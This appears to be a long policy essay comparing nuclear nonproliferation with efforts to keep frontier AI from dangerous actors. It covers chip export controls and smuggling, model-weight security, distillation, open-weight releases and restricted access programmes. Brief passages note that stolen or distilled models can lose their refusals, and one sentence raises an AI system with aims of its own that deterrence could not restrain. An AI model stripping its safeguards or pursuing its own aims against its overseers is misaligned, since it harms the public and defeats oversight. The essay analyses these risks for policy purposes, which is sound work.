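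Iran is a more serious test. It hasn't let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA can't verify what has happened to its stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). In September 2026 the agency voted to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider leaving the treaty, Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. By 23 November a senior member of parliament had promised that parliament would pass an exit law quickly once the leadership decided to leave, according to the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026).

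The recognised members are also doing little to keep their side of the bargain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February. President Trump declined a Russian offer to observe its main limits for another year and has threatened to resume nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

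Iran stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitted inspectors for years, and was bombed before it had a weapon. North Korea left the treaty, built weapons, and has not been attacked. Iran's critics say it broke its obligations, but a government that fears attack may still conclude from these cases that finishing a bomb quickly is safer than stopping halfway. An actor could reason the same way about transformative AI if others tried to keep it away by force.

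### Admission by date

Under the NPT, whether a state may have nuclear weapons depends on the date of its first test, not on its government's character. China qualified because it tested in 1964, under Mao, one of Althaus and Baumann's main examples of malevolence. Sweden and Switzerland both explored building nuclear weapons and gave up the idea, yet the treaty excludes them as firmly as it excludes Libya. The nuclear group is closed, but it doesn't select for good conduct, whereas Casper's exclusivity turns away only dangerous actors.

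A date is practical because even governments that distrust each other can agree on it. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on who had tested a nuclear weapon, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide, even though they could never have agreed on which of them was fit to have one.

The rule also worked because the date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature. If negotiators had announced in 1960 that membership would close in 1967, every undecided government would have had a reason to build a weapon sooner. An AI treaty that admitted anyone who had trained a sufficiently powerful model by some future date would have the same effect, and the reckless developers the group is meant to keep out would be the most likely to rush.

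### When deterrence can replace exclusion

Some of the actors who joined the nuclear group looked like the people it should have kept out. Stalin had nuclear weapons for more than three years and Mao for nearly twelve. In 1957, Mao told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. American officials were alarmed enough to consider attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test. Neither ruler used the weapons, which is evidence against the third premise of Casper's argument, that only exclusion would reliably stop a bad actor.

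The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. A ruler who attacks a nuclear-armed state risks losing his own cities, and even a small chance that a few of the victim's bombs survive should deter him. He doesn't have to be kind or wise for this to work, as long as he wants to stay alive and in power.

Scott Sagan replied that rulers depend on military organisations to handle nuclear weapons. Officers in these organisations may favour striking a rival before its arsenal is ready, or may fail to protect their own weapons against a surprise attack. Complicated command systems also have accidents. Waltz and Sagan published their exchange as a book in 1995 and continued it in later editions.

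Waltz and Sagan could both cite India and Pakistan as evidence. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as local militants crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, in Kashmir, and the two armies fought for weeks. Waltz could point out that the war stayed small, while Sagan could answer that it still happened, and that Pakistan's generals seem to have thought their new weapons made the operation safe.

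The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence for Waltz's view than it seems. The ten states have possessed nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has used one in war since Nagasaki. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of doing so, there would still be about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of no use in that time. That chance falls to 5 per cent only if the yearly risk is 0.6 per cent. The record therefore suggests that the average owner isn't very dangerous, but it is also consistent with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, at which ten owners would have a 39 per cent chance of a catastrophe within 50 years.

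Deterrence also depends on the victim knowing who attacked and being able to strike back, and on the attacker having something to lose. Many bad actors don't meet these conditions. States have territory, cities and rulers who want to survive, but a group like Aum Shinrikyo has no cities to threaten, and members of the apocalyptic residual accept their own destruction by definition. Exclusion has kept nuclear weapons from such people, because no one has given or sold them a bomb and they can't make the material for one themselves.

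With transformative AI, the conditions for deterrence might fail even for states. A government may be unable to prove who released a pathogen or launched a cyberattack. If Herd is right that the first successful attack could be final, the victim would have no chance to retaliate. Some strategists hope to deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI project before it succeeds, which would at least not depend on the victim surviving an attack. Deterrence could probably replace exclusion in part among a few cautious governments, but would do very little against terrorists or an AI system with aims of its own.

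### How AI compares with the bomb

Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need something scarce. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) call this the one fortunate similarity. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and an advanced AI model needs advanced chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reply that chips are much harder to withhold than nuclear material. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

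Horowitz and Kahn contrast this with nuclear technology's dependence on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials", but they overstate the difference. Many countries have uranium ore. The bottleneck is the industrial skill to enrich it, or to run a reactor and extract plutonium from the spent fuel, and making advanced chips also takes rare industrial skill. The deeper difference is that a bomb will always need several kilograms of fissile metal, whereas nobody knows how few chips a dangerous model will need in ten years.

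The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that AI models can be copied. A state that acquires one bomb can't duplicate it, and moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges across a border is, as Klyman and Piliero note, relatively easy to notice. Someone who acquires one copy of a model can make a thousand more, so controls on inputs must have most of their effect before anyone publishes or steals the weights.

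Nuclear technology also has much less civilian value than AI. Horowitz and Kahn put its share of the world's energy at under 10 per cent. A country can also run a nuclear power station on imported fuel without learning to enrich uranium. Klyman and Piliero argue that this leaves a clear line between peaceful and military use, and that AI has no such line because a model that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

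In practice the line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurrier. Fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station contains 4.5 per cent uranium-235, and enriching natural uranium that far takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000 and found that such help made recipients more likely to pursue and acquire weapons. Even training scientists had this effect. Miller responds in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civilian programme also draws attention to a secret military one and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Both can be true, and Miller's finding suggests that supplying a technology with conditions attached can sometimes restrain the recipients. Conditions might also restrain a customer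 who depends on access to a company's AI model, but not one who has downloaded the weights.

Governments own the world's nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies released 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments released two. Private development means there are more actors to watch, most of them under pressure to sell what they make. But a government has far more power over a company on its own territory than over a foreign state, since it can audit the company, license it or take it over. Private ownership is therefore an obstacle mainly when the company's own government doesn't want to restrain it.

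The last difference Horowitz and Kahn describe is that a state either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even a crude old bomb changes how others treat it. The value of an AI model, however, depends on how good it is compared with its rivals, so no single event marks a country's entry into the group. A nuclear test also shakes the ground enough for instruments on other continents to record it, whereas a company can finish training a powerful model and keep it to itself for months.

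This argument works better for competition between states than for terrorism. A model two years out of date is of little use to an army whose opponent has the latest one. But a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, and an old model that is good enough will remain so until defences improve.

The lack of a clear threshold also makes AI harder to inspect. Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the IAEA can go on using its figure of 8 kg for decades. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. Regulators have used training compute, but better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same ability. If inspectors look for training runs above 100 units of compute, and the amount needed halves each year, about 3 units will be enough after five years. The inspectors would have to lower their threshold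 to match, and watch many more and much smaller data centres.

The IAEA is also an awkward model because its compulsory inspections apply to states that have promised not to build weapons, while the five recognised nuclear states choose which facilities to open to inspectors. An AI agency designed the same way would closely inspect everyone except the developers of the most dangerous systems.

### The dispute over the analogy

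Horowitz and Kahn conclude from these differences that nonproliferation is the wrong framework for AI. They see the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. Export controls on chips might give a country some time but would not stop the technology from spreading. Horowitz and Kahn would prefer to build on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" would take effort away from this.

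Klyman and Piliero would similarly focus more on limiting what states do with AI than on limiting what AI they have. The United States and China can't stop each other from acquiring the means to hack, but in 2015 their presidents pledged not to use hacking to steal intellectual property. A 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies restricted dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting either side's fleet.

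Standards and pledges can restrain actors who have a reputation to protect or who want others to keep their side of a deal. They don't restrain people who want mass death, who are the most important people to exclude. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the danger from such people is established. They compare the help AI gives with weapons to the help a physics doctorate gives, and nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. This comparison has become less convincing. Anthropic judged in 2026 that one of its models, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and a model's help is far quicker to obtain than a doctorate. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. Their case is therefore stronger for the AI of 2025 than for the transformative systems that Casper has in mind.

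In a comment on the article, a reader who describes having worked on nonproliferation agreements in the 1970s and 80s made the opposite objection, that control of uranium and plutonium was lost long ago, since nine countries have nuclear weapons. The comment overstates the failure, given how many countries Kennedy expected to have them, but nuclear exclusion never depended on a perfect barrier. Imperfect controls on chips might likewise be worth having if they kept most dangerous actors out for long enough to prepare defences.

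Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds. Many of the 43 works don't assume that AI closely resembles nuclear weapons. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals behave. Others study failures like the Baruch Plan, or use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology. Finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also worthwhile. This is a sound defence of studying nuclear history, but Horowitz and Kahn could accept all of it, because they object to copying nuclear institutions.

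Some nuclear precedents do not depend on scarce materials. The United States shared the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone without authorisation from setting off a weapon, with the Soviet Union. Each side was safer if the other's bombs were harder to steal or misuse, and the same could be true of AI models. Ding, another scholar Hatz reviews, cautions that sharing more complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing how its own systems work.

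Even the lessons that apply to AI may take too long to put into practice. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb. In the 22 years between the Baruch Plan and the NPT, the number of nuclear states grew from one to six, including Israel. In Raschka's comparison, the best open-weight AI model was only 93 days behind the leading closed ones.

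## Keeping chips, models and research from outsiders

An outsider who wants their own frontier AI model needs either chips and the research explaining how to train it, or a copy of an existing model's weights. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose withholding all of these. Under "compute security", governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling. "Information security" would protect weights and research ideas from spies and disloyal employees. "AI security" would prevent people who can only use a model from getting dangerous help from it.

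Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do not expect to keep it from rival superpowers, which they would deter by threatening sabotage. American chip controls, the part of the plan with the longest record, mostly target China. Their record therefore shows how well a government can withhold chips from a rich, technically advanced country, which is much harder than withholding a large cluster from a terrorist group.

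### Why advanced chips are scarce

Chips are easier to withhold than weights or ideas because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. A newcomer would have to match the skills of both TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, and ASML, which supplies TSMC's chipmaking machines. Chinese firms are trying to do this. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025. But many had defects, and the supply was split among several developers, which made large training runs much harder. A shortage of fast memory also limits how many finished chips China can assemble.

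Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned a larger share.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an outsider without chips will have weaker AI. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests, and steady improvement as compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that somebody with a thousandth of the leaders' chips can't match them this year, but it doesn't show that a particular dangerous ability will always take as much compute as it takes today.

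### What the export rules forbid

The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since both tightened and loosened them. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it relented in July. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the stronger H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) accordingly replaced a presumption of refusing licences for such sales with case-by-case review.

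The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that nobody on a forbidden list uses the chips remotely. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of everything China could make for itself that year. Far fewer had arrived by November, about 40,000 according to Grunewald (2026) in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*.

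Chinese companies could also legally use chips they could not import by renting them, for example in a data centre in Malaysia, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS had begun mapping these rentals after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to bring remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments.

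According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a yardstick, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Data centres already providing this much compute to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

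The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers. The Commerce Secretary considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries "higher-than-normal" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The new control closes an important gap, but it applies only when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which gives a Chinese customer a reason to buy through shell companies. The threshold of 760 H100s also shows that the rule is aimed at companies training frontier models, which need far more chips than that, rather than at small groups running a downloaded model, which need far fewer.

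### How a chip could prove where it is

Export controls depend on paperwork and on inspectors who visit data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose strengthening both. Sellers would identify every chip and its recipient, and report each resale or move. Cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still in place, and satellites would look for undeclared data centres. Officials would watch obsolete chips being destroyed so that nobody could secretly resell them.

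They also want the chips to report their location. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signals have covered at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signals travel faster. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there. With several servers, the check can locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

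A chip could then shut down if it left its permitted area. It could also require a digital licence that has to be renewed regularly, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved group, so that a thief could not combine thousands of stolen chips into a training cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues believe manufacturers could add much of this to existing chips through firmware, the software closest to the hardware.

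They don't claim these measures would be perfect. An owner who plans to smuggle chips has no reason to install the update unless the chips stop working without it. A location check also can't reveal who is using a chip, so an H100 that stays in Malaysia would pass even if a customer in Shanghai used it remotely all day.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

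Epoch AI estimated this total in two ways. It added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated the size of the Chinese black market from the number of sellers and the volume each one handled. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling. Before any allowance for false allegations, 282,000 known chips imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators have uncovered 80 per cent of the smuggling, and 2.8 million if they have uncovered 10 per cent.

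Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so that would be about a million H100s. This is within Epoch AI's range, though the claim dates from almost a year after Epoch AI's estimate.

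Courts have confirmed very little of this so far.

| Case | Allegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Servers worth about $2.5 billion went to a front company, which sent many of them on to China | Prosecutors charged a co-founder in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | An audit could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips it had imported | The company denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them |
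| Aperia | The company diverted about 10,000 H100s | The chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s reached China | A plea deal supports the figure |

Grunewald notes that in most of these cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. The Bangkok firm in the Super Micro case reportedly received servers that would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A seller could have checked that without new technology, but sellers earn money by not checking. One alleged beneficiary is Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. According to Chinese financing documents, it rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, acquired them through a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

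Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and legal rentals abroad together supply almost half of China's AI compute. The share depends on which compute is counted as China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the total. Counting chips and Western cloud access gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and counting the work that Chinese companies need done gives about 2.8 million. Smuggled chips alone would be roughly a quarter of either total.

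The controls leak badly, but they still matter. Even with smuggled chips, Chinese companies had only about 8 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is very little for the world's second-largest economy. The controls are not the only reason, since China itself discouraged imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. Black-market buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price. The controls therefore raise the price of chips more than they block access to them, which most hinders buyers who need hundreds of thousands of chips.

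A terrorist group would need fewer chips. In a year, the 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case could do about as much computing as OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. That is far below the frontier of 2026, but as algorithms improve, the same chips can produce a stronger model each year.

### What a thief gets with the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights, like someone who downloads an open-weight model, can train away its refusals and use it without the developer seeing. They need only enough chips to run it.

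A developer can keep a model's weights from outsiders because, until somebody publishes them, they exist only on machines that the developer controls. But weights are much harder to guard than plutonium. Researchers need access to them, machines have to decrypt them to run the model, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. The model wasn't dangerous, but the leak shows that gated access is likely to be brief if approved users receive copies.

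Intelligence agencies have had the same problem with other valuable files. In 2017 a group published hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency, which had no way to take them back. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and Russian military hackers used one of the tools in an attack that cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion.

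In 2024 researchers at RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

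Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said the new measures should stop criminal groups, terrorists and most corporate spies, but not states that targeted the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. This level of protection is close to RAND's third level. One measure limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which gives the company more time to notice a theft. Copying a terabyte of model weights would take under two minutes at 10 gigabytes per second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte per second.

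Hendrycks and colleagues think the third level is about the right target. They recommend that companies require two forms of identification at login, limit employees' access to what they need for their jobs, and run programmes to detect insider threats. They also want governments to help with background checks and share information about foreign hackers. But they call security against a superpower "implausible". Achieving it could take years of extreme effort, and companies might have to move their staff to an isolated site and dismiss many of them. They think publishing a model would be worse than having a rival state steal it, because terrorists would get it too.

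That ranking seems right, but a stolen model is also more likely to become public, because more people then have to guard it. Suppose each holder has a 3 per cent chance per year of letting the weights leak to the public. The chance of a leak within five years is then about 14 per cent with one holder and about 53 per cent with five. Tolerating theft by states therefore makes it harder to keep the model from everyone else.

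American law currently does little to keep model weights from outsiders. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control for the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule that tightened controls on rented chips also removed the export classification for model weights, although the government had used export controls as recently as that June to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models.

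### Research that people carry in their heads

Research ideas are harder still to withhold, because an employee can take them to another company without copying anything. The courts can punish people who do copy. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 Ding had copied confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers while setting up his own company in China. The conviction could deter others, but it came too late to recover what he took.

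Employees who change jobs probably spread more knowledge than spies do. California, where many leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and their company released a rival chatbot about two years after it started.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more coercive route, in which a researcher at an American company visits family in a rival country and officials there demand confidential ideas before letting the researcher leave. They still oppose excluding foreigners. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of the remaining staff would have trouble getting a security clearance. Dismissing the foreign researchers would immediately send their knowledge and talent abroad.

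Companies can also decline to publish. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments secret. They had already told the US government. This secrecy is sensible because it needs to last only until people have replaced the weak methods, when the findings lose most of their value to attackers.

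It may not last long, though. Two companies made such findings at about the same time, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too. Outsiders rediscovered an earlier secret in the same field after about four years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at MIT, who knew nothing of Cocks's work, published an equivalent method in 1977. The British government kept Cocks's work secret until 1997, but by then the method had been widely used for years.

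Thousands of well-paid people are trying to work out how to train better models. Training methods are therefore likely to stay secret for less time than a weakness that few people are looking for.

### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a developer keeps its weights secure, rivals can buy its model's answers and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. The campaign that Anthropic later attributed to three Chinese laboratories averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A busy legitimate customer could match that, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts to find the campaign. Smaller efforts would be harder to spot, and two accounts that active could supply the 1,000 examples that are sometimes enough to fine-tune a capable model.

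The safeguards that Hendrycks and colleagues include under AI security do little to stop a company from copying a model's skill at programming or reasoning. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and install "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons. Some systems with these protections have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got past them. But a company can copy a model's skills by asking it harmless questions, and the resulting model may not refuse dangerous requests that the original would.

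Distillation is most useful to organisations that already have a good model and plenty of chips. A terrorist group could get most of the same benefit more easily by downloading somebody else's model. The danger for exclusivity is that a well-equipped company will distil a guarded model and publish the result.

### Weights that developers give away

Developers freely released the weights of most models that outsiders control today. Casper now regards such releases as unavoidable. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models: Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable*, he shows that the use of open-weight models has grown exponentially.

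Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. They compare it with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they see as evidence that rival states will cooperate against weapons nobody can control. It is hard to say when a model has reached that threshold. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outscored nearly all virologists on a troubleshooting test. If that test defines an expert, and open-weight models have stayed within a year of the leading models, then open-weight models have already passed the threshold. If the test is instead whether a model helps people succeed in a laboratory, the trial with novices suggests that the chatbots of mid-2025 had not reached it. Negotiators would have to choose a test before they could agree on a ban, and developers who want to release weights would argue for a demanding one.

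A ban on publishing model weights also has to cover every capable developer. If ten companies can build a model and just one publishes the weights, anyone can still download them.

### How long exclusion can last

Chip controls and better security would not have stopped the developers in Casper's example from 2022 from building rival image generators. Each had its own chips and researchers, and all of them could read the same published work. In August 2022, Stability AI also published the weights of a comparable generator, Stable Diffusion, about four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

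The gap is about as short for the language models of 2026. Raschka found a Chinese open-weight model to be 93 days behind the closed leaders, which are American, so the best public Chinese model was at most 93 days behind on the same measure. AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking.

An outsider who had to build a model alone on a small budget would wait much longer. Suppose that an ability costs *C* to build today and that the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*k*ᵗ. An outsider with a budget of *B* can afford it once *C*/*k*ᵗ has fallen to *B*, which happens after

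*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*k*)

years. Better algorithms have roughly tripled what a given amount of compute can achieve each year since 2014, so 3 is a reasonable value for *k*, even before chips get cheaper. The uncertainty is large. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, but their range ran from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to values of *k* between 5.3 and 1.8. If AI speeds up AI research enough, *k* could rise further. The table shows how long different outsiders would wait for an ability that costs $1 billion today.

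| Outsider's budget | *k* = 1.8 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $1 million | 11.8 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

A leading model probably costs somewhat less at present, since Bengio and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the starting cost is $500 million and *k* stays at 3, an outsider with $10 million would wait about 3.6 years instead of 4.2.

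The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the delay from chip controls. If having to smuggle chips doubles their price, and chips make up nearly all of the cost, the outsider waits an extra ln 2 / ln 3 years, or about eight months. This delay is worth having only if somebody uses it to prepare.

The formula also shows that the leading open-weight developers can't be poor outsiders. At *k* = 3, the cost of an ability falls by only about a quarter in 93 days. A company that matches the leaders that quickly must be able to spend nearly as much as they did, or must have learned from their ideas or their models' answers. It then releases its model to people who couldn't have paid to develop it. Somebody with $1 million would have to wait about six years to afford to build the model in the table, but could download a similar one after three months. A theft could eliminate the wait. Copied weights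 therefore matter much more than falling costs, and the wait depends on whichever capable developer is least careful with its weights or most willing to release them.

The formula also leaves out the leaders' own progress. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for the 4.2 years it takes the cost of an ability to fall from $1 billion to $10 million, the computing power sold each quarter would be about 47 times as large, and better algorithms would let each chip achieve about 100 times as much. The outsider would have caught up with an old model but would be as far as ever from the newest. That gap would protect the leaders from being overtaken, and their newer models could help defenders repair what the old one can attack. But it would not protect anyone from a weapon against which there is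 no defence, and the old model may be good enough to make one.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" but value it because it gives governments time to strengthen their defences. At present, they have about three to seven months before anyone able to run a large downloaded model can get similar capabilities. Better security at American companies would add little time while other developers publish models nearly as good. Extending the delay even to two years, the time an outsider with $100 million would need to build a $1 billion model, would require governments to stop the publication of dangerous weights in both China and the United States.

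## Choosing who may use the strongest models

Developers who keep a model's weights private still have to decide who may use it. Exclusivity is about who controls a model, and customers don't control one that its developer can switch off. But a harmful customer may get what they need before the developer notices.

### When use is as dangerous as control

A developer's chance of stopping a harmful customer depends on how much help the customer needs. Suppose the developer has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing each harmful request and closing the account. A user who needs 10 harmful answers gets all of them about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰), while one who needs 500 succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Monitoring therefore works better against a long hacking campaign than against someone who needs one missing step in making a nerve agent. But users can divide a long project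 among many accounts, as Anthropic says the three Chinese laboratories did when they distilled Claude.

A user who gets a working exploit from a model keeps it even after losing the account. Using the model is therefore as useful to an attacker as controlling it whenever the model finishes its part in the attack before anyone reacts. Better models make this more likely, because they may do in one request what now takes hundreds.

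Monitoring also needs records. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens safeguards for approved security workers, normally requires members to let the company keep their data. But organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models can use them inside the programme without Anthropic keeping their data. These organisations are presumably among its most trusted customers, and their accounts would be especially useful to a thief.

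Access to a frontier model comes in several levels.

| Who has access | What they can do | What still restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Run the model without safeguards and, in some jobs, copy or retrain it | Colleagues and internal security |
| A government | Test the model and its safeguards before release | Its agreement with the developer, and the law |
| Selected partners | Use a version with few safeguards for agreed work | Contracts, monitoring and loss of access |
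| Vetted users | Use a version with safeguards loosened for their kind of work | Identity checks, the remaining safeguards, monitoring and loss of access |
| The public | Use a version with full safeguards | Safeguards, monitoring and loss of access |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Run, copy and retrain the model | Their supply of chips |

The number of users matters as well as their character. If one person in a million belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, 200 partner organisations with 75 users each would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of including one such person, even if they hired at random. A public release to 200 million users would include about 200. A model can therefore be safe enough for partners but too dangerous for the public.

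### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made roughly this judgement on 7 April 2026, when it announced it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free usage. Partners were to use the model only to find and fix weaknesses.

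Anthropic chose the partners itself, mainly based on their work, though it was discussing the model with US officials. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to host such projects.

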